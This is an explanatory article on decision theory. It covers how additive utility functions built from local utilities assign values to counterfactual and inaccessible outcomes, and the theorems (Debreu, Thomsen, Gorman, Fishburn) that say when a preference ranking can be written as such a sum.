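# Utility functions as sums over local properties of the world, and the values they give to counterfactual outcomes

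## Outcomes, utility functions and outcomes that do not happen

In decision theory, a utility function assigns a number to each way the world could go, with higher numbers for the ways an agent prefers. People often build one by scoring each part of the world separately, such as each day or each person, and adding up the scores. The resulting function gives a value to every combination of parts, including combinations that never occur.

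Suppose an agent chooses between staying in (A) and going for a walk (B) on Monday, and again on Tuesday. Overnight it forgets Monday completely, so it wakes on Tuesday with exactly the beliefs and evidence it had on Monday morning. It also decides by a fixed procedure with no randomness, so it will make the same choice on both days. The outcome "A on Monday, B on Tuesday" will therefore never occur. Some standard methods of choosing still need a value for outcomes like this, and changing that value can reverse which option they select.

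### Outcomes and their parts

An outcome is a description of everything the agent cares about in one way the world could go. If the agent cares only about how it spends the two days, two letters are enough, with Monday's first, and there are four outcomes: AA, AB, BA and BB. If it also cares about the weather, "AB" is incomplete and does not describe an outcome. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a flat hunter who cares only about size, location and monthly cost. For this person, a list such as "40 square metres, central, £500" covers everything that matters, and any two flats with the same list are equally good.

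Each entry in such a list belongs to a component, which is a place, time, person or state at which outcomes can differ. In the two-day case, the components are Monday and Tuesday. A local property is something that holds at a single component and is described without reference to the others. For example, "A on Monday" is a local property of Monday, but "the same as on Monday" is not a local property of Tuesday, because checking it requires looking at Monday too.

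A utility function U gives each outcome a number. For example, U(AB) is the value of staying in on Monday and walking on Tuesday. U is additive when the utility of every outcome is a sum of local utilities, one for each component. Here, that means U(AB) = u_1(A) + u_2(B), where u_1 scores what happens on Monday and u_2 what happens on Tuesday. (The textbook calls components "attributes" and local utilities "subvalues".) The functions u_1 and u_2 can differ, so a walk on Monday may be worth more than a walk on Tuesday.

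*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* distinguishes a local utility from the value of a piece of news, which is easily confused with it. The flat hunter may be sorry to learn that they will live in a flat of 200 square metres, because a flat that big is probably expensive and badly placed. The size can still have a high subvalue, which measures what the size contributes when cost and location are held fixed.

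Suppose that, for the forgetful agent, AA is worth 0 and BB is worth 1. Telling the agent that it will walk on Monday in effect tells it that it will walk on Tuesday as well, so the news is worth the full 1. Working out how much of that 1 belongs to Monday means keeping Tuesday's walk and changing only Monday, which is a comparison of BB with AB. The split therefore depends on the value of AB, an outcome that cannot happen.

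A policy specifies what the agent does in every situation it may face. An agent that remembered Monday would face two different situations and could follow any of four policies, one for each outcome. The forgetful agent faces the same situation twice, so it has only two policies to choose from, always A and always B.

This changes if the agent has a coin to toss each morning. The policy "walk if it lands heads" can lead to any of the four outcomes, each with probability one quarter if the coin is fair. Decision theorists evaluate such a policy by its expected utility, which is the sum of the outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by the probability that the policy leads to that outcome. Here the expected utility is (U(AA) + U(AB) + U(BA) + U(BB))/4. The agent with the coin needs values for AB and BA because they might happen.

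### Three ways of not happening

A counterfactual outcome is one that does not happen, whether or not the agent could have brought it about. Most outcomes are counterfactual. For example, ten independent yes-or-no components make 1,024 combinations, and at most one of them can happen. The others fail to happen for different reasons, and the case for giving them values also differs.

Often an outcome does not happen only because the agent chose something else. *Models of decision-making based on logical counterfactuals*, a set of slides for a talk by Vladimir Slepnev, starts from a very simple decision problem, in which an agent is offered chocolate and gets it only by saying yes. An agent that says yes because chocolate is better than no chocolate has put a value on having none, which then does not happen. Any theory that ranks acts by their results has to include such values, because if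 it had a value only for the result of the act the agent will choose, there would be nothing to compare that value with.

Even this familiar case becomes strange when the agent is deterministic. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein consider a decision procedure that is part of a deterministic world, so there is exactly one action it will select. Supposing that it selects another means supposing that a fixed calculation has a different result, which is logically impossible. They call this kind of counterfactual a "counterpossible". They hold that a decision theory for such agents needs counterpossibles, but they knew of no adequate formal method for evaluating them.

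Their difficulty concerns which outcome an act would lead to, which is a separate question from what that outcome is worth. One of their own examples shows the difference. Three actions, High, Med and Low, yield 3, 2 and 1, and a certain agent always outputs Low. A program looks for the agent's best action by searching for proofs of the form "if the agent does this, the result is that", starting with the best result. One can prove that the agent does not choose Med, and in ordinary logic anything follows from a false premise, so "if Med, then 3" has a proof. If the program tries Med before High, it recommends Med. The program had the right values for all three results but connected Med to the wrong result, so a better utility function would not have helped.

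AB fails to happen for another reason. The forgetful agent could stay in on Monday, and it could walk on Tuesday, but neither of its policies does both. An outcome is accessible if at least one available policy can bring it about, and inaccessible otherwise. When the agent walks on both days, AA is counterfactual but accessible, while AB and BA are inaccessible. Accessibility depends on which policies are available, as in the coin example, where adding a source of chance each morning makes all four outcomes accessible.

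Whether a theory of choice needs values for inaccessible outcomes depends on the theory. Soares and Fallenstein describe a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical deterministic agents, each of which knows that the other is its copy. If both cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Since identical agents make the same choice, the outcomes in which only one defects are inaccessible.

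Causal decision theory, which Soares and Fallenstein call the modern academic standard, evaluates an act by changing that act in a causal model and leaving alone whatever the act does not cause, including the other agent's choice. If the other agent cooperates with probability p, cooperating has expected utility 2p + 0(1 − p) = 2p, and defecting has 3p + 1(1 − p) = 2p + 1. Defecting is better by 1 whatever p is. Each sum includes a payoff that no run of this game can produce.

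Updateless decision theory, which grew out of work by Wei Dai and Eliezer Yudkowsky, treats the agent as choosing what the shared procedure outputs wherever it runs. If the procedure outputs "cooperate", both agents cooperate and get 2 each, and if it outputs "defect", they get 1 each. The theory therefore recommends cooperation without using the payoffs 0 and 3. Soares and Fallenstein argue against defecting, but acknowledge that many decision theorists still think it rational to defect against a perfect copy of oneself.

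Suppose the rules of the game left out the payoffs of 0 and 3 and gave only those that identical agents can reach, 2 and 1. Someone running the causal calculation would then have to supply the two missing payoffs, and might pick 1.5 for each. The expected payoff would be 2p + 1.5(1 − p) = 1.5 + 0.5p for cooperating and 1.5p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 0.5p for defecting, so cooperating would be better by 0.5, again for every p. The recommendation would change from defecting to cooperating, even though nothing that can actually happen in the game would have changed.

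Other outcomes cannot happen for reasons unrelated to the agent's policies. The statistician Leonard Savage built a theory of choice from states, which are ways that things outside the agent's control might be, and consequences, which are what the agent ends up with. An act is a function that assigns a consequence to each state, and every such function counts as an act. Suppose Tuesday is either wet or dry, and one of the consequences is "soaked by Tuesday's rain". Savage's acts then include one that leaves the agent soaked by Tuesday's rain on a dry Tuesday. The agent could not perform this act even with a better memory or a coin to flip, because the consequence contradicts the state.

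An agent that already has probabilities for rain and utilities for getting wet can decide about its walk without considering this act. It needs only the value of a soaking when it rains and the value of a pleasant hour when it does not. Savage's theorem derives the probabilities and utilities from the agent's preferences among acts, and it requires the agent to rank the impossible ones too. So here too, whether a value is needed depends on what one is using the theory to do.

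### Where the question comes from

The idea that a sum over local properties could supply the missing values comes from a short exchange of comments on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and decision theory. On 3 September 2015 Vanessa Kosoy, then writing as Squark, posted *[LINK] Vladimir Slepnev talks about logical counterfactuals*, which linked to a video of Slepnev's talk to the forum's Tel Aviv meetup. *Logical Counterfactuals, Tel Aviv* (2015) had announced the talk for 4 August. A logical counterfactual is a claim about what would follow if a fixed calculation had a different result, as in the deterministic cases above.

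Towards the end of the talk, Slepnev digressed to Sleeping Beauty, a puzzle about someone who wakes once or twice, depending on a coin toss, and cannot remember an earlier waking. Charlie Steiner, whose forum profile gives his earlier username as Manfred, criticized the digression in a comment under the post. Kosoy replied that she agreed with Slepnev. Most of the thread's ten comments are Steiner and Kosoy arguing about whether Beauty has a probability for what day it is.

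Steiner granted that his view required utilities for outcomes in which an agent chooses differently on two days she can't tell apart, but he thought this was harmless. In his examples, a bet and a sports match on a particular day, the utility function was "a sum of the utilities of local properties of the universe", and this sum already included the values he needed. Kosoy answered that there is no canonical way to assign such utilities in general.

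Both remarks can be true. Steiner meant a function written as a sum from the start, so the local utilities are known and the value of AB follows by addition. Kosoy meant the general case, in which one may know only the values of the accessible outcomes. Steiner also considered this case, and wondered whether one could choose the other values freely as long as the whole function was a sum. Values chosen this way form an additive extension, which keeps the accessible values unchanged and makes the whole function additive.

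The first question is whether a sum exists, and for some utility functions it does not. Steiner himself described a game in which the agent chooses A or B on each of two days and gets a reward only if the two choices differ. No pair of daily scores adds up to that pattern of rewards. The second question is whether, when a sum does exist, the values it gives are the only ones possible.

The Prisoner's Dilemma between copies gives a first answer to this second question. The payoffs 2, 0, 3 and 1 are a sum, in which an agent gets 2 if the other agent cooperates, plus 1 if it defects itself. The version that assigns 1.5 to both outcomes in which the agents act differently is also a sum, of 1 plus 0.5 for each agent that cooperates. The two utility functions assign the same values to every outcome identical agents can produce, but causal decision theory recommends defection under the first and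 cooperation under the second.

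## How a sum of local utilities gives values to unlisted outcomes

For outcomes with n components, an additive utility function has the form

U(x_1, ..., x_n) = u_1(x_1) + ... + u_n(x_n),

where x_i is the local property at component i and u_i(x_i) is its local utility. To value an outcome, one looks up the score at each component and adds. No step asks whether the combination has ever occurred, or could. Once every option at every component has a score, every combination has a value.

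*Separability*, an earlier version of a chapter in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, gives the example of a person with two basic desires, to be rich and to be famous. Being rich contributes 2, being famous contributes 1, and lacking either contributes 0. Being both is then worth 3, being only rich 2, being only famous 1, and being neither 0. Even if fame always brought money, being famous without being rich would still be worth 1 to this person, because 0 + 1 = 1.

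### Three totals and the fourth

One can also start from totals and work back. Take the agent with a coin to toss each morning, for whom all four outcomes are possible, and suppose that U(AA) = 0, U(AB) = 1 and U(BA) = 2. Going from AA to BA changes only Monday and adds 2. Going from AA to AB changes only Tuesday and adds 1. In a sum, a change on Monday adds the same amount whatever happens on Tuesday, so walking on both days must be worth 0 + 2 + 1 = 3. The general rule is

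U(AB) + U(BA) = U(AA) + U(BB).

The two sides are equal because each is the sum of u_1(A), u_1(B), u_2(A) and u_2(B). Any three of the totals therefore determine the fourth.

They fix it only if U really is a sum, and the three totals give no evidence about that, since any three numbers whatever fit some pair of daily scores. Perhaps the agent enjoys a second walk less when it has already had one, and BB is worth 2.5. The interaction measures the discrepancy:

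U(AA) + U(BB) − U(AB) − U(BA) = 0 + 2.5 − 1 − 2 = −0.5.

The true value of BB differs from the predicted 3 by this amount. The value of Tuesday's walk also changes by this amount depending on what happened on Monday, since the walk adds 1 after a day in and only 0.5 after another walk.

Better daily scores can spread this error across the outcomes but cannot remove it. Every sum has an interaction of zero, so subtracting one from U leaves four errors whose interaction is still −0.5. At least one of those errors must be 0.125 or more in size, because the interaction adds two of them and subtracts the other two. The best additive approximation to a two-by-two table therefore misses at least one outcome by a quarter of the interaction's size. Here, the sum with values 0.125, 0.875, 1.875 and 2.625 for AA, AB, BA and BB misses each true value by exactly 0.125.

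*Factored Utility*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, describes the two ways additivity can fail when each component is something one either has or lacks. Two things are complements, with a positive interaction, if having one makes the other more valuable, as with a flight and a hotel room for the same day. They are substitutes, with a negative interaction, if having one makes the other less valuable, as with two outings on one day for somebody who would enjoy only one. The same two outings can instead be complements if both are at the far end of a long journey, because the journey may be worth making only for the two together.

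The sign of the interaction means less when the labels are neutral, such as A and B, because swapping the two letters on Tuesday alone turns −0.5 into 0.5. The size depends on the unit of utility, so doubling every utility doubles the interaction. Adding a constant to every total leaves the interaction unchanged, because the constant is added twice and subtracted twice.

### How many numbers a sum needs

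The same method works with more components. We take any outcome as a reference, change one component at a time, and record how much each change adds. The value of any other outcome is the reference value plus the recorded amounts for the components where the two differ.

If there are n components with k options each, a sum of local utilities takes one number for the reference outcome and k − 1 numbers for the alternatives at each component, or n(k − 1) + 1 in all. A table with a separate number for every combination takes k^n.

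| Components | Options at each | Numbers in a full table | Numbers in a sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 16 | 5 |
| 10 | 2 | 1,024 | 11 |
| 10 | 3 | 59,049 | 21 |

Each further three-option component triples the size of the full table and adds only two numbers to the sum.

The row with four components matches an example in MIT Sloan course material on conjoint analysis, a market-research method for estimating how much people value individual product features from their judgements of whole products. The example is a handheld GPS device. Each version locates the user to within 5 or 50 feet, has a sharp 3D display or a 2D one, runs for 12 or 32 hours, and costs $150 or $250. A simple study would show people pictures of all 16 versions and ask them to rate each one.

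If a buyer's utility function is a sum with one term for each of a device's four features, her ratings of five versions are enough to calculate the values of the versions she hasn't rated. Suppose she gives 20 points to the least attractive version, which has 50-foot accuracy, a 2D display, a 12-hour battery and a price of $250. She gives 50 to the same device with 5-foot accuracy, 30 with a 3D display, 35 with a longer battery and 45 at a lower price. The improvements are then worth 30, 10, 15 and 25 points. A device with only the accuracy and battery improved gets 20 + 30 + 15 = 65, and one with all four improvements gets 100. The five versions have to differ in the right ways. If all five had 5-foot accuracy, for example, her ratings would not show how much she values accuracy.

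However, five ratings cannot reveal an interaction between features. A buyer who goes on week-long hikes might care about the display only if the battery lasts. The sum would then give the wrong value to every device with both features, and detecting the error would take a sixth rating.

### Asking about one component at a time

Additivity makes the questions easier as well as fewer. *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2012) describes how an interviewer can learn most of an additive utility function from questions that mention a single component. Suppose the manufacturer adds a 20-hour battery. The interviewer offers the GPS buyer a choice between 20 hours for certain and a gamble that gives 32 hours with probability p and 12 hours otherwise, and adjusts p until she is indifferent. If that happens at p = 0.6, the utility of 20 hours is 60 per cent of the way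 from that of the worst battery to that of the best. She can answer without knowing the price or the display, because they add the same amount of utility to both options.

Such answers place each option between the worst and the best at its own component, but they don't show whether the battery matters more than the price. To put the components on a common scale, the interviewer has to ask about full outcomes, specifically those that set one component to its best or worst level and keep the rest at the reference. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2012) counts 2n such outcomes for n components, or n if the reference is also the worst outcome. The buyer's earlier ratings already put the components on a common scale. If her points measure utility, the 32-hour battery adds 15, so the 20-hour battery adds 0.6 × 15 = 9.

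With ten components and three options each, the 21 numbers are ten answers about middle options, ten component weights and one value for the reference outcome. Local questions matter in practice because, according to research that Braziunas and Boutilier cite, people struggle to keep more than five or six attributes in mind at once.

The two researchers tried their methods on a car-rental problem with 26 attributes, each with two to nine possible values, and about 61 billion possible configurations. Their model used generalized additive independence (the "GAI" of the titles), in which each term of the sum depends on a small group of attributes, and an attribute may belong to several groups. The model had 13 groups of up to five attributes and needed 378 numbers. A pure sum, with one term per attribute, would have needed at most 26 × 8 + 1 = 209. The extra numbers represent interactions within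 each group.

The researchers measured progress by regret, which is the most a recommended car could fall short of the best one under any utility function consistent with the answers so far. Most of their questioning strategies, including some that asked only local questions, cut regret from 0.30 to 0.05 in fewer than 40 questions. Only the strategies that also asked about full outcomes brought it to zero, as expected if local answers do not determine the common scale. The users were simulated, with randomly drawn utilities, so the result shows how fast correct answers narrow down a utility function. Real people may answer less reliably.

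A grouped sum can still give values to unlisted outcomes. Suppose tiredness carries over from each day to the next but no further, so that over three days the utility is one score for Monday and Tuesday together plus another for Tuesday and Wednesday together. Then

U(BBB) = U(BBA) + U(ABB) − U(ABA).

The same two-by-two rule applies to Monday and Wednesday when Tuesday is held at B. For three days with two options each, a full table needs eight numbers, this model needs six, and a pure sum needs four.

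### What is arbitrary in the local utilities

Different local utilities can produce the same totals. As *Factored Utility* notes, one can add a constant to one term and subtract it from another without changing any total. In the additive version of the two-day example, staying in scores 0 on both days, and walking scores 2 on Monday and 1 on Tuesday. Now add 10 to both of Monday's scores and take 10 from both of Tuesday's:

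| | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| A (stay in) | 10 | −10 |
| B (walk) | 12 | −9 |

The totals for AA, AB, BA and BB are still 0, 1, 2 and 3. The difference between two options at one component also stays the same. A walk adds 2 on Monday and 1 on Tuesday under either set of scores, so we can still conclude that Monday's walk adds more. The new scores don't show that walking on Tuesday is bad, or that Monday as a whole matters more than Tuesday.

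When the totals cover all combinations, they determine the local utilities except for a constant added to each component's utilities, and these constants must sum to zero. This is because the totals of two outcomes that differ only at component i differ by the difference between two values of u_i, so the totals fix every such difference. Ten components with three options each have 30 local utilities, and subtracting the nine constants that can be chosen freely gives the 21 numbers counted above.

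Unlike adding a constant, doubling Monday's scores and leaving Tuesday's alone changes the agent's preferences. The value of BA rises from 2 to 4 while AB stays at 1, and the agent would now give up more on Tuesday for a walk on Monday.

*Factored Utility* removes the arbitrary part with a canonical form, an agreed way of writing the sum that leaves only one set of numbers. Each local utility runs from 0, for the local property in the worst outcome, to 1, for the one in the best outcome. Each component also gets a weight, and the weights add up to 1. For the person who wants wealth and fame, the weights are 2/3 and 1/3. This also fixes the unit and zero of the totals, which now run from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 3. *Preferences and Utility*, the matching section in a newer edition of the textbook, adds that one can find each number in such a form without considering the others.

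When groups overlap, the terms can change in more ways without changing the total. In the three-day model, adding any function of Tuesday's choice to the first term and subtracting it from the second leaves every total the same. Braziunas and Boutilier give an example in which such a shift changes the first term's values for two options from 10 and 5 to 5 and 10. So we can't always tell from a single term of a grouped sum which of two options is better, as we can in a pure sum.

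### Having local utilities and inferring them

So far, the local utilities have sometimes come from the agent and sometimes from the totals. The source matters a great deal for outcomes that cannot happen.

Steiner gave no figures for his two examples in *[LINK] Vladimir Slepnev talks about logical counterfactuals*, the bet and the match, so the figures here are added. In the first, someone offers the forgetful agent a bet each morning that today is Monday, which wins £2 on Monday and loses £1 on Tuesday. A is declining, B is accepting, and each pound is worth 1. In the second, A is leaving the television off and B is switching it on. The match is on Monday, and seeing it is worth 1. Nothing on television on Tuesday matters to the agent.

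| Outcome | Utility with the bet | Utility with the match |
|---|---|---|
| AA | 0 | 0 |
| BB | 2 − 1 = 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| BA | 2 | 1 |
| AB | −1 | 0 |

The forgetful agent can reach only AA and BB, but the value of BA is still clear in both cases. The bettor cares about what it wins each day, so accepting on Monday but declining on Tuesday would be worth the £2 it would win. The viewer would see the match under BA. Each agent starts with local utilities, and the totals follow from them.

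Someone who knows only the first two rows cannot tell the bettor from the viewer. Those rows fit a Monday score of 2 and a Tuesday score of −1 for option B, and they also fit 1 and 0, or any other pair that adds up to 1. Switching between these pairs resembles the harmless shifting of constants, but a harmless shift adds the same constant to both of Monday's scores. This one changes the score for B and not the score for A, so AA and BB keep their values while BA and AB change.

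Steiner suspected that choosing the missing values freely would neglect causal information. In these examples, that information would determine the missing values. Anyone who learns that the match is on Monday knows that Monday's viewing produces the whole value of 1, which can't be worked out from the totals for AA and BB alone.

The bettor's values are settled because its rule covers every combination, and such a rule doesn't have to be a sum. If the bettor needs £2 for a bus fare and has no use for any other amount, BA is worth 1 and the other three outcomes are worth 0. The interaction is −1, so no daily scores can add up to these values, but the value of BA is as definite as before. The original bettor's utility function is additive only because each pound is worth the same to it however many others it wins.

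Someone who has only total utilities, and no rule for calculating them, has to assume that U is a sum of local utilities to get values for unlisted outcomes. If the totals cover all four outcomes, writing U as a sum gives a shorter description but no new values. If they cover three, the assumption determines the fourth. If they cover only AA and BB, it requires the values of AB and BA to add up to 1 but doesn't determine either one.

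## When a utility function over all combinations is a sum

Suppose an agent can compare all combinations of local properties, including those that never occur. (Sums behave differently when only some combinations can occur.) If the agent's utilities are given as a full table of numbers, we can test whether U is a sum by arithmetic. U is a sum exactly when the interaction is zero for every pair of components and every pair of options for each component, whatever the other components are.

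Usually, though, the numbers come from preferences, and preferences between outcomes that are certain only give a ranking, which many functions can represent. For example, if U = xy and x and y can each be 1 or 2, the outcomes (1,1), (1,2), (2,1) and (2,2) have the values 1, 2, 2 and 4, so the interaction is 1 + 4 − 2 − 2 = 1. The logarithm of U ranks the four outcomes the same way and is a sum, because log(xy) = log x + log y. Fishburn (1970) points out in *Utility Theory for Decision Making* that a ranking is additive if at least one sum represents it, and that other functions for the same ranking need not be sums. An agent may therefore rank outcomes additively even though the utilities it uses for gambles are not a sum.

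### Separability

Preferences over a group of components are separable if they do not depend on the values of the other components. If the agent likes one arrangement of the group at least as much as another when the other components have certain values, it must still do so when they have any other values.

Paul Weirich's 2015 chapter, also called *Separability*, gives an example that meets the condition. A diner prefers ham sandwiches to beef ones, with or without cheese, and prefers either kind with cheese. From worst to best, the order is plain beef, beef with cheese, plain ham, ham with cheese. If ham scores 2, cheese scores 1 and everything else scores 0, the totals are 0, 1, 2 and 3, which match that order.

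Complementary goods violate the condition. In *Lecture Notes on Separable Preferences*, the economist Ted Bergstrom describes a commuter who would rather drive to work than cycle and needs ten gallons of gasoline a week to drive. She prefers a car to a bicycle if she has ten gallons, but prefers the bicycle if she has no gasoline. No sum can produce this reversal, because the score for gasoline is the same on both sides of each comparison and cancels out. The scores of any components held fixed cancel in the same way, so every additive ranking is separable for every group of components.

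Preferences about each component can be independent of the other components even when preferences about groups of components are not. In the textbook chapter *Separability*, a flat hunter prefers 50 square metres in the centre to 40 square metres at the beach when both cost £500, but has the opposite preference when both cost £400. This person may still prefer a larger flat to a smaller one whenever location and price are the same, and have equally stable preferences about location alone and price alone. The chapter calls this weak separability. Strong separability requires the same independence for groups of components, and the flat hunter violates it because the ranking of size and location together depends on the price.

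### Two components and the Thomsen condition

With two components there are no larger groups to check, and separability is too weak to guarantee a sum. Fishburn gives a counterexample in which the first component x can be 1, 2 or 3, the second component y can be 1, 3 or 5, and the agent ranks outcomes by xy + x^y:

| | y = 1 | y = 3 | y = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| x = 2 | 4 | 14 | 42 |
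| x = 3 | 6 | 36 | 258 |

The numbers rise along every row and down every column, so more of either component is always better and the ranking is separable. Starting from (1,1), raising x to 2 is exactly as good as raising y to 3, since both give the value 4. Likewise, raising y to 5 is exactly as good as raising x to 3, since both give 6. If the ranking were additive, raising x to 2 and y to 5 together would therefore be as good as raising both x and y to 3. But (2,5) has the value 42 and (3,3) has 36.

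The rule that this ranking breaks is the Thomsen condition. Writing ~ for "exactly as good as", it requires that

if (x_1, z_2) ~ (z_1, y_2) and (z_1, x_2) ~ (y_1, z_2), then (x_1, x_2) ~ (y_1, y_2).

Every sum satisfies the Thomsen condition, because adding the two equations and cancelling the terms that appear on both sides gives the required equality. A closely related condition, double cancellation, replaces "exactly as good as" with "at least as good as". With only two components and two options each, the Thomsen condition adds nothing, and any separable ranking fits some sum.

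The same problem can arise with infinitely many options. Bergstrom considers U = x + y + xy², where x and y can be any non-negative amounts. Both (1,1) and (3,0) have the value 3, and both (3,2) and (8,1) have the value 17. If the ranking were additive, these two ties would imply that (1,2) ties with (8,0), but their values are 7 and 8.

For smooth functions he offers a quicker test. If a ranking is additive, the logarithm of the ratio of U's two partial derivatives is a function of x plus a function of y. Here the ratio is (1 + y²)/(1 + 2xy), and the term 2xy prevents its logarithm from splitting this way. For U = 1 + x + y + xy the ratio is (1 + y)/(1 + x), which passes the test. This U equals (1 + x)(1 + y), so its logarithm is the sum log(1 + x) + log(1 + y).

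Gérard Debreu's *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (1983, a reprint of his 1960 paper) treats the problem geometrically. A graph of x against y has vertical lines, horizontal lines and indifference curves, which join outcomes that the agent finds equally good. Utility can be written as a sum if the plane can be stretched so that all three families become parallel straight lines. In that case, lines and curves drawn from any starting point close up into a hexagon. Gerhard Thomsen proved the underlying geometric result for smooth curves, and Wilhelm Blaschke later proved it in general.

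### Debreu's theorem for three or more components

With at least three components, strong separability can take the place of the Thomsen condition. In Fishburn's version, Debreu's theorem has five conditions:

- The agent's ranking of all combinations is complete and transitive.
- Every component matters, meaning that the agent prefers one outcome to another in some pair that differs only there.
- Preferences over every group of components are separable from the rest.
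- The options at each component form a connected and topologically separable space. "Connected" means that the space does not fall into two separate open pieces. An interval of numbers is connected, while a list of two or more isolated options is not. "Topologically separable" has nothing to do with preferences. It means that some countable set of options comes arbitrarily close to every option, as fractions do on the number line.
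- Preferences are continuous, so if one outcome is better than another, a small enough change to either does not alter this.

Under these conditions there are continuous local utilities whose sum represents the ranking. Two components need double cancellation as well.

The proof builds a scale from the agent's trade-offs. It counts a small improvement at component 1 as one step, and a change at component 2 that the agent finds exactly as good as one step there. Two steps at component 1, with component 2 at its starting point, are defined to be exactly as good as one step at each component. Repeating this gives evenly spaced marks at both components, and the local utility of a mark is its number of steps. The Thomsen condition guarantees that combinations with the same total number of steps are equally good, so two steps at component 1 and one at component 2 are as good as one and two. Repeatedly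 halving the steps gives finer marks, and continuity determines the values between them.

A third component makes the Thomsen condition follow from separability. Suppose the third component is at c and the two ties in the condition's "if" clause hold. Find an option s at the third component for which (z_1, z_2, s) ~ (x_1, z_2, c). Having s instead of c is then worth exactly as much as having x_1 instead of z_1. By the first tie, it is also worth exactly as much as having y_2 instead of z_2. Separability lets us make these exchanges whatever the remaining component is, so

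(x_1, x_2, c) ~ (z_1, x_2, s) ~ (y_1, z_2, s) ~ (y_1, y_2, c).

The middle step is the second tie with s in place of c. A suitable s exists when the changes are small enough, and the proof extends the result to larger changes by combining small ones.

Duncan Luce and John Tukey replaced the topological conditions with the assumption that the agent can always offset a change in one component with a change in another. They also assumed that enough equal steps add up to more than any given improvement.

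### How much a ranking determines

Under Debreu's conditions, any other local utilities v_i whose sum represents the same ranking satisfy

v_i(x_i) = a·u_i(x_i) + b_i,

where a is a positive number common to all components and each b_i is a constant. For smooth, increasing local utilities, Bergstrom gives a short proof. Suppose the sums U and V represent the same ranking. Then V = F(U) for some increasing function F. Differentiating by x_i gives v_i′ = F′(U)·u_i′. The left side does not depend on any other component x_j, so differentiating again by x_j gives 0 = F″(U)·u_i′·u_j′. The slopes u_i′ and u_j′ are positive, so F″ is zero and F is a straight line.

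So if an additive utility function must represent such a ranking, the ranking determines whether one improvement adds, say, twice as much utility as another. The diner's ranking of four sandwiches doesn't determine how many times more ham adds than cheese, because scoring ham 100 instead of 2 leaves the order the same.

For finite sets, separability can be too weak to guarantee that a sum exists, even with three or more components, although the textbook chapter *Separability* mentions a further technical condition only for uncountably many combinations. The exact test, as Fishburn explains, pairs off the outcomes in two equally long lists in which every local property appears equally often. In a sum, both lists have the same total, so it cannot happen that every outcome in one list is at least as good as its partner in the other and at least one is better. A finite ranking fits some sum exactly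 when no such lists, of any length, violate this rule. Separability is the rule for lists of two, and the Thomsen condition comes from lists of three, but no single length is enough for every finite set.

Fishburn recommends deliberately looking for violations, and stresses that additive utilities may not exist in cases where they would be very convenient.

### Overlapping groups and Gorman's theorem

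Checking strong separability directly takes many tests, since ten components have 1,022 groups that contain at least one component but not all of them. The economist W. M. Gorman showed in 1968 that checking a few overlapping groups can be enough. Suppose two groups share some components, and each also has some of its own. If preferences over each group are separable from everything outside it, then the shared part, the two unshared parts and the combined group are separable too. The combined group's utility can then be written as a sum over the three parts.

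For example, suppose an agent's ranking of plans for Monday and Tuesday does not depend on Wednesday, and its ranking of plans for Tuesday and Wednesday does not depend on Monday. Its ranking of all three days is then additive, so there is no need to check Monday and Wednesday as a pair. For ten days in a row, checking the nine pairs of neighbouring days is enough. The theorem still assumes that the ranking is continuous and that each component can make a difference whatever the others are.

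Separability also has to be strict, meaning that a preference within a group stays the same when the rest changes. *Notes on separable preferences* (1984) gives examples in which the theorem fails for non-strict separability, which allows a preference to turn into a tie but not to reverse. A simple case is U = xyz, where each component can be zero or more. When z is positive, the agent prefers larger products xy. When z is zero, all combinations of x and y tie. No preference over a pair of components ever reverses, but a sum can't represent these preferences, because a change to x and y that adds value to a sum at one z adds the same value at every z.

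### Rankings of outcomes and rankings of lotteries

Finding a sum that fits the ranking of outcomes is not enough for an agent that also faces chance. A lottery gives each of several outcomes a known probability, and the agent values it by expected utility. Return to U = xy:

| | Using xy | Using log(xy) |
|---|---|---|
| (1,1) or (2,2), each with probability ½ | (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5 | (0 + 1.39)/2 ≈ 0.69 |
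| (1,2) or (2,1), each with probability ½ | (2 + 2)/2 = 2 | (0.69 + 0.69)/2 = 0.69 |

In both lotteries, each component is equally likely to be 1 or 2, and the lotteries differ only in which values occur together. An agent with utility function xy prefers the first lottery, while one with log(xy) is indifferent, although both rank certain outcomes the same way. Two utility functions that give the same expected-utility ranking of all lotteries can differ only in their unit and zero. Changing these can rescale an interaction of 1 but cannot make it zero, so no sum represents the first agent's preferences over lotteries.

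The condition that Fishburn (1965), in *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets*, uses to rule this out concerns pairs of lotteries. The agent must be indifferent between two lotteries whenever each component, taken by itself, has the same probabilities in both. This is called additive independence. With two components, it is enough to compare certain fifty-fifty lotteries. Fix a reference outcome (r, s). For every x and y, the agent must be indifferent between an even chance of (x, y) or (r, s) and an even chance of (x, s) or (r, y). In terms of expected utility,

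U(x, y) + U(r, s) = U(x, s) + U(r, y).

The interaction is therefore zero, and we can take u_1(x) = U(x, s) and u_2(y) = U(r, y) − U(r, s) as local utilities. With three components, we compare two lotteries. The first gives (x, y, z) with probability 1/3 and the reference outcome otherwise. The second gives an equal chance of each of the three outcomes that change one component of the reference outcome to its value in (x, y, z). If the agent is indifferent between the two lotteries for every (x, y, z), U is again a sum.

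This result does not require continuity or restrict the options, so it applies to two days with two options each, where Debreu's theorem does not. But it assumes more about the agent's preferences. Someone who mainly wants to avoid two bad days in a row will prefer a lottery that guarantees one good day to one that makes both days good or both bad with equal probability. The condition fails for that person, even if more pleasure on either day is always better.

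The difference affects the values of missing outcomes. Suppose we know only that (1,1), (1,2) and (2,1) are worth 1, 2 and 2. If the utilities are a sum, (2,2) is worth 2 + 2 − 1 = 3. If they are a product of local scores, it is worth 2 × 2/1 = 4. Both functions rank the four outcomes in the same order. But tossing a fair coin each morning, with heads giving 2 and tails 1, has an expected utility of 2 under the sum and 2.25 under the product. An additive ranking of outcomes therefore does not determine which value to use when calculating expected utility.

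### Sums over overlapping groups

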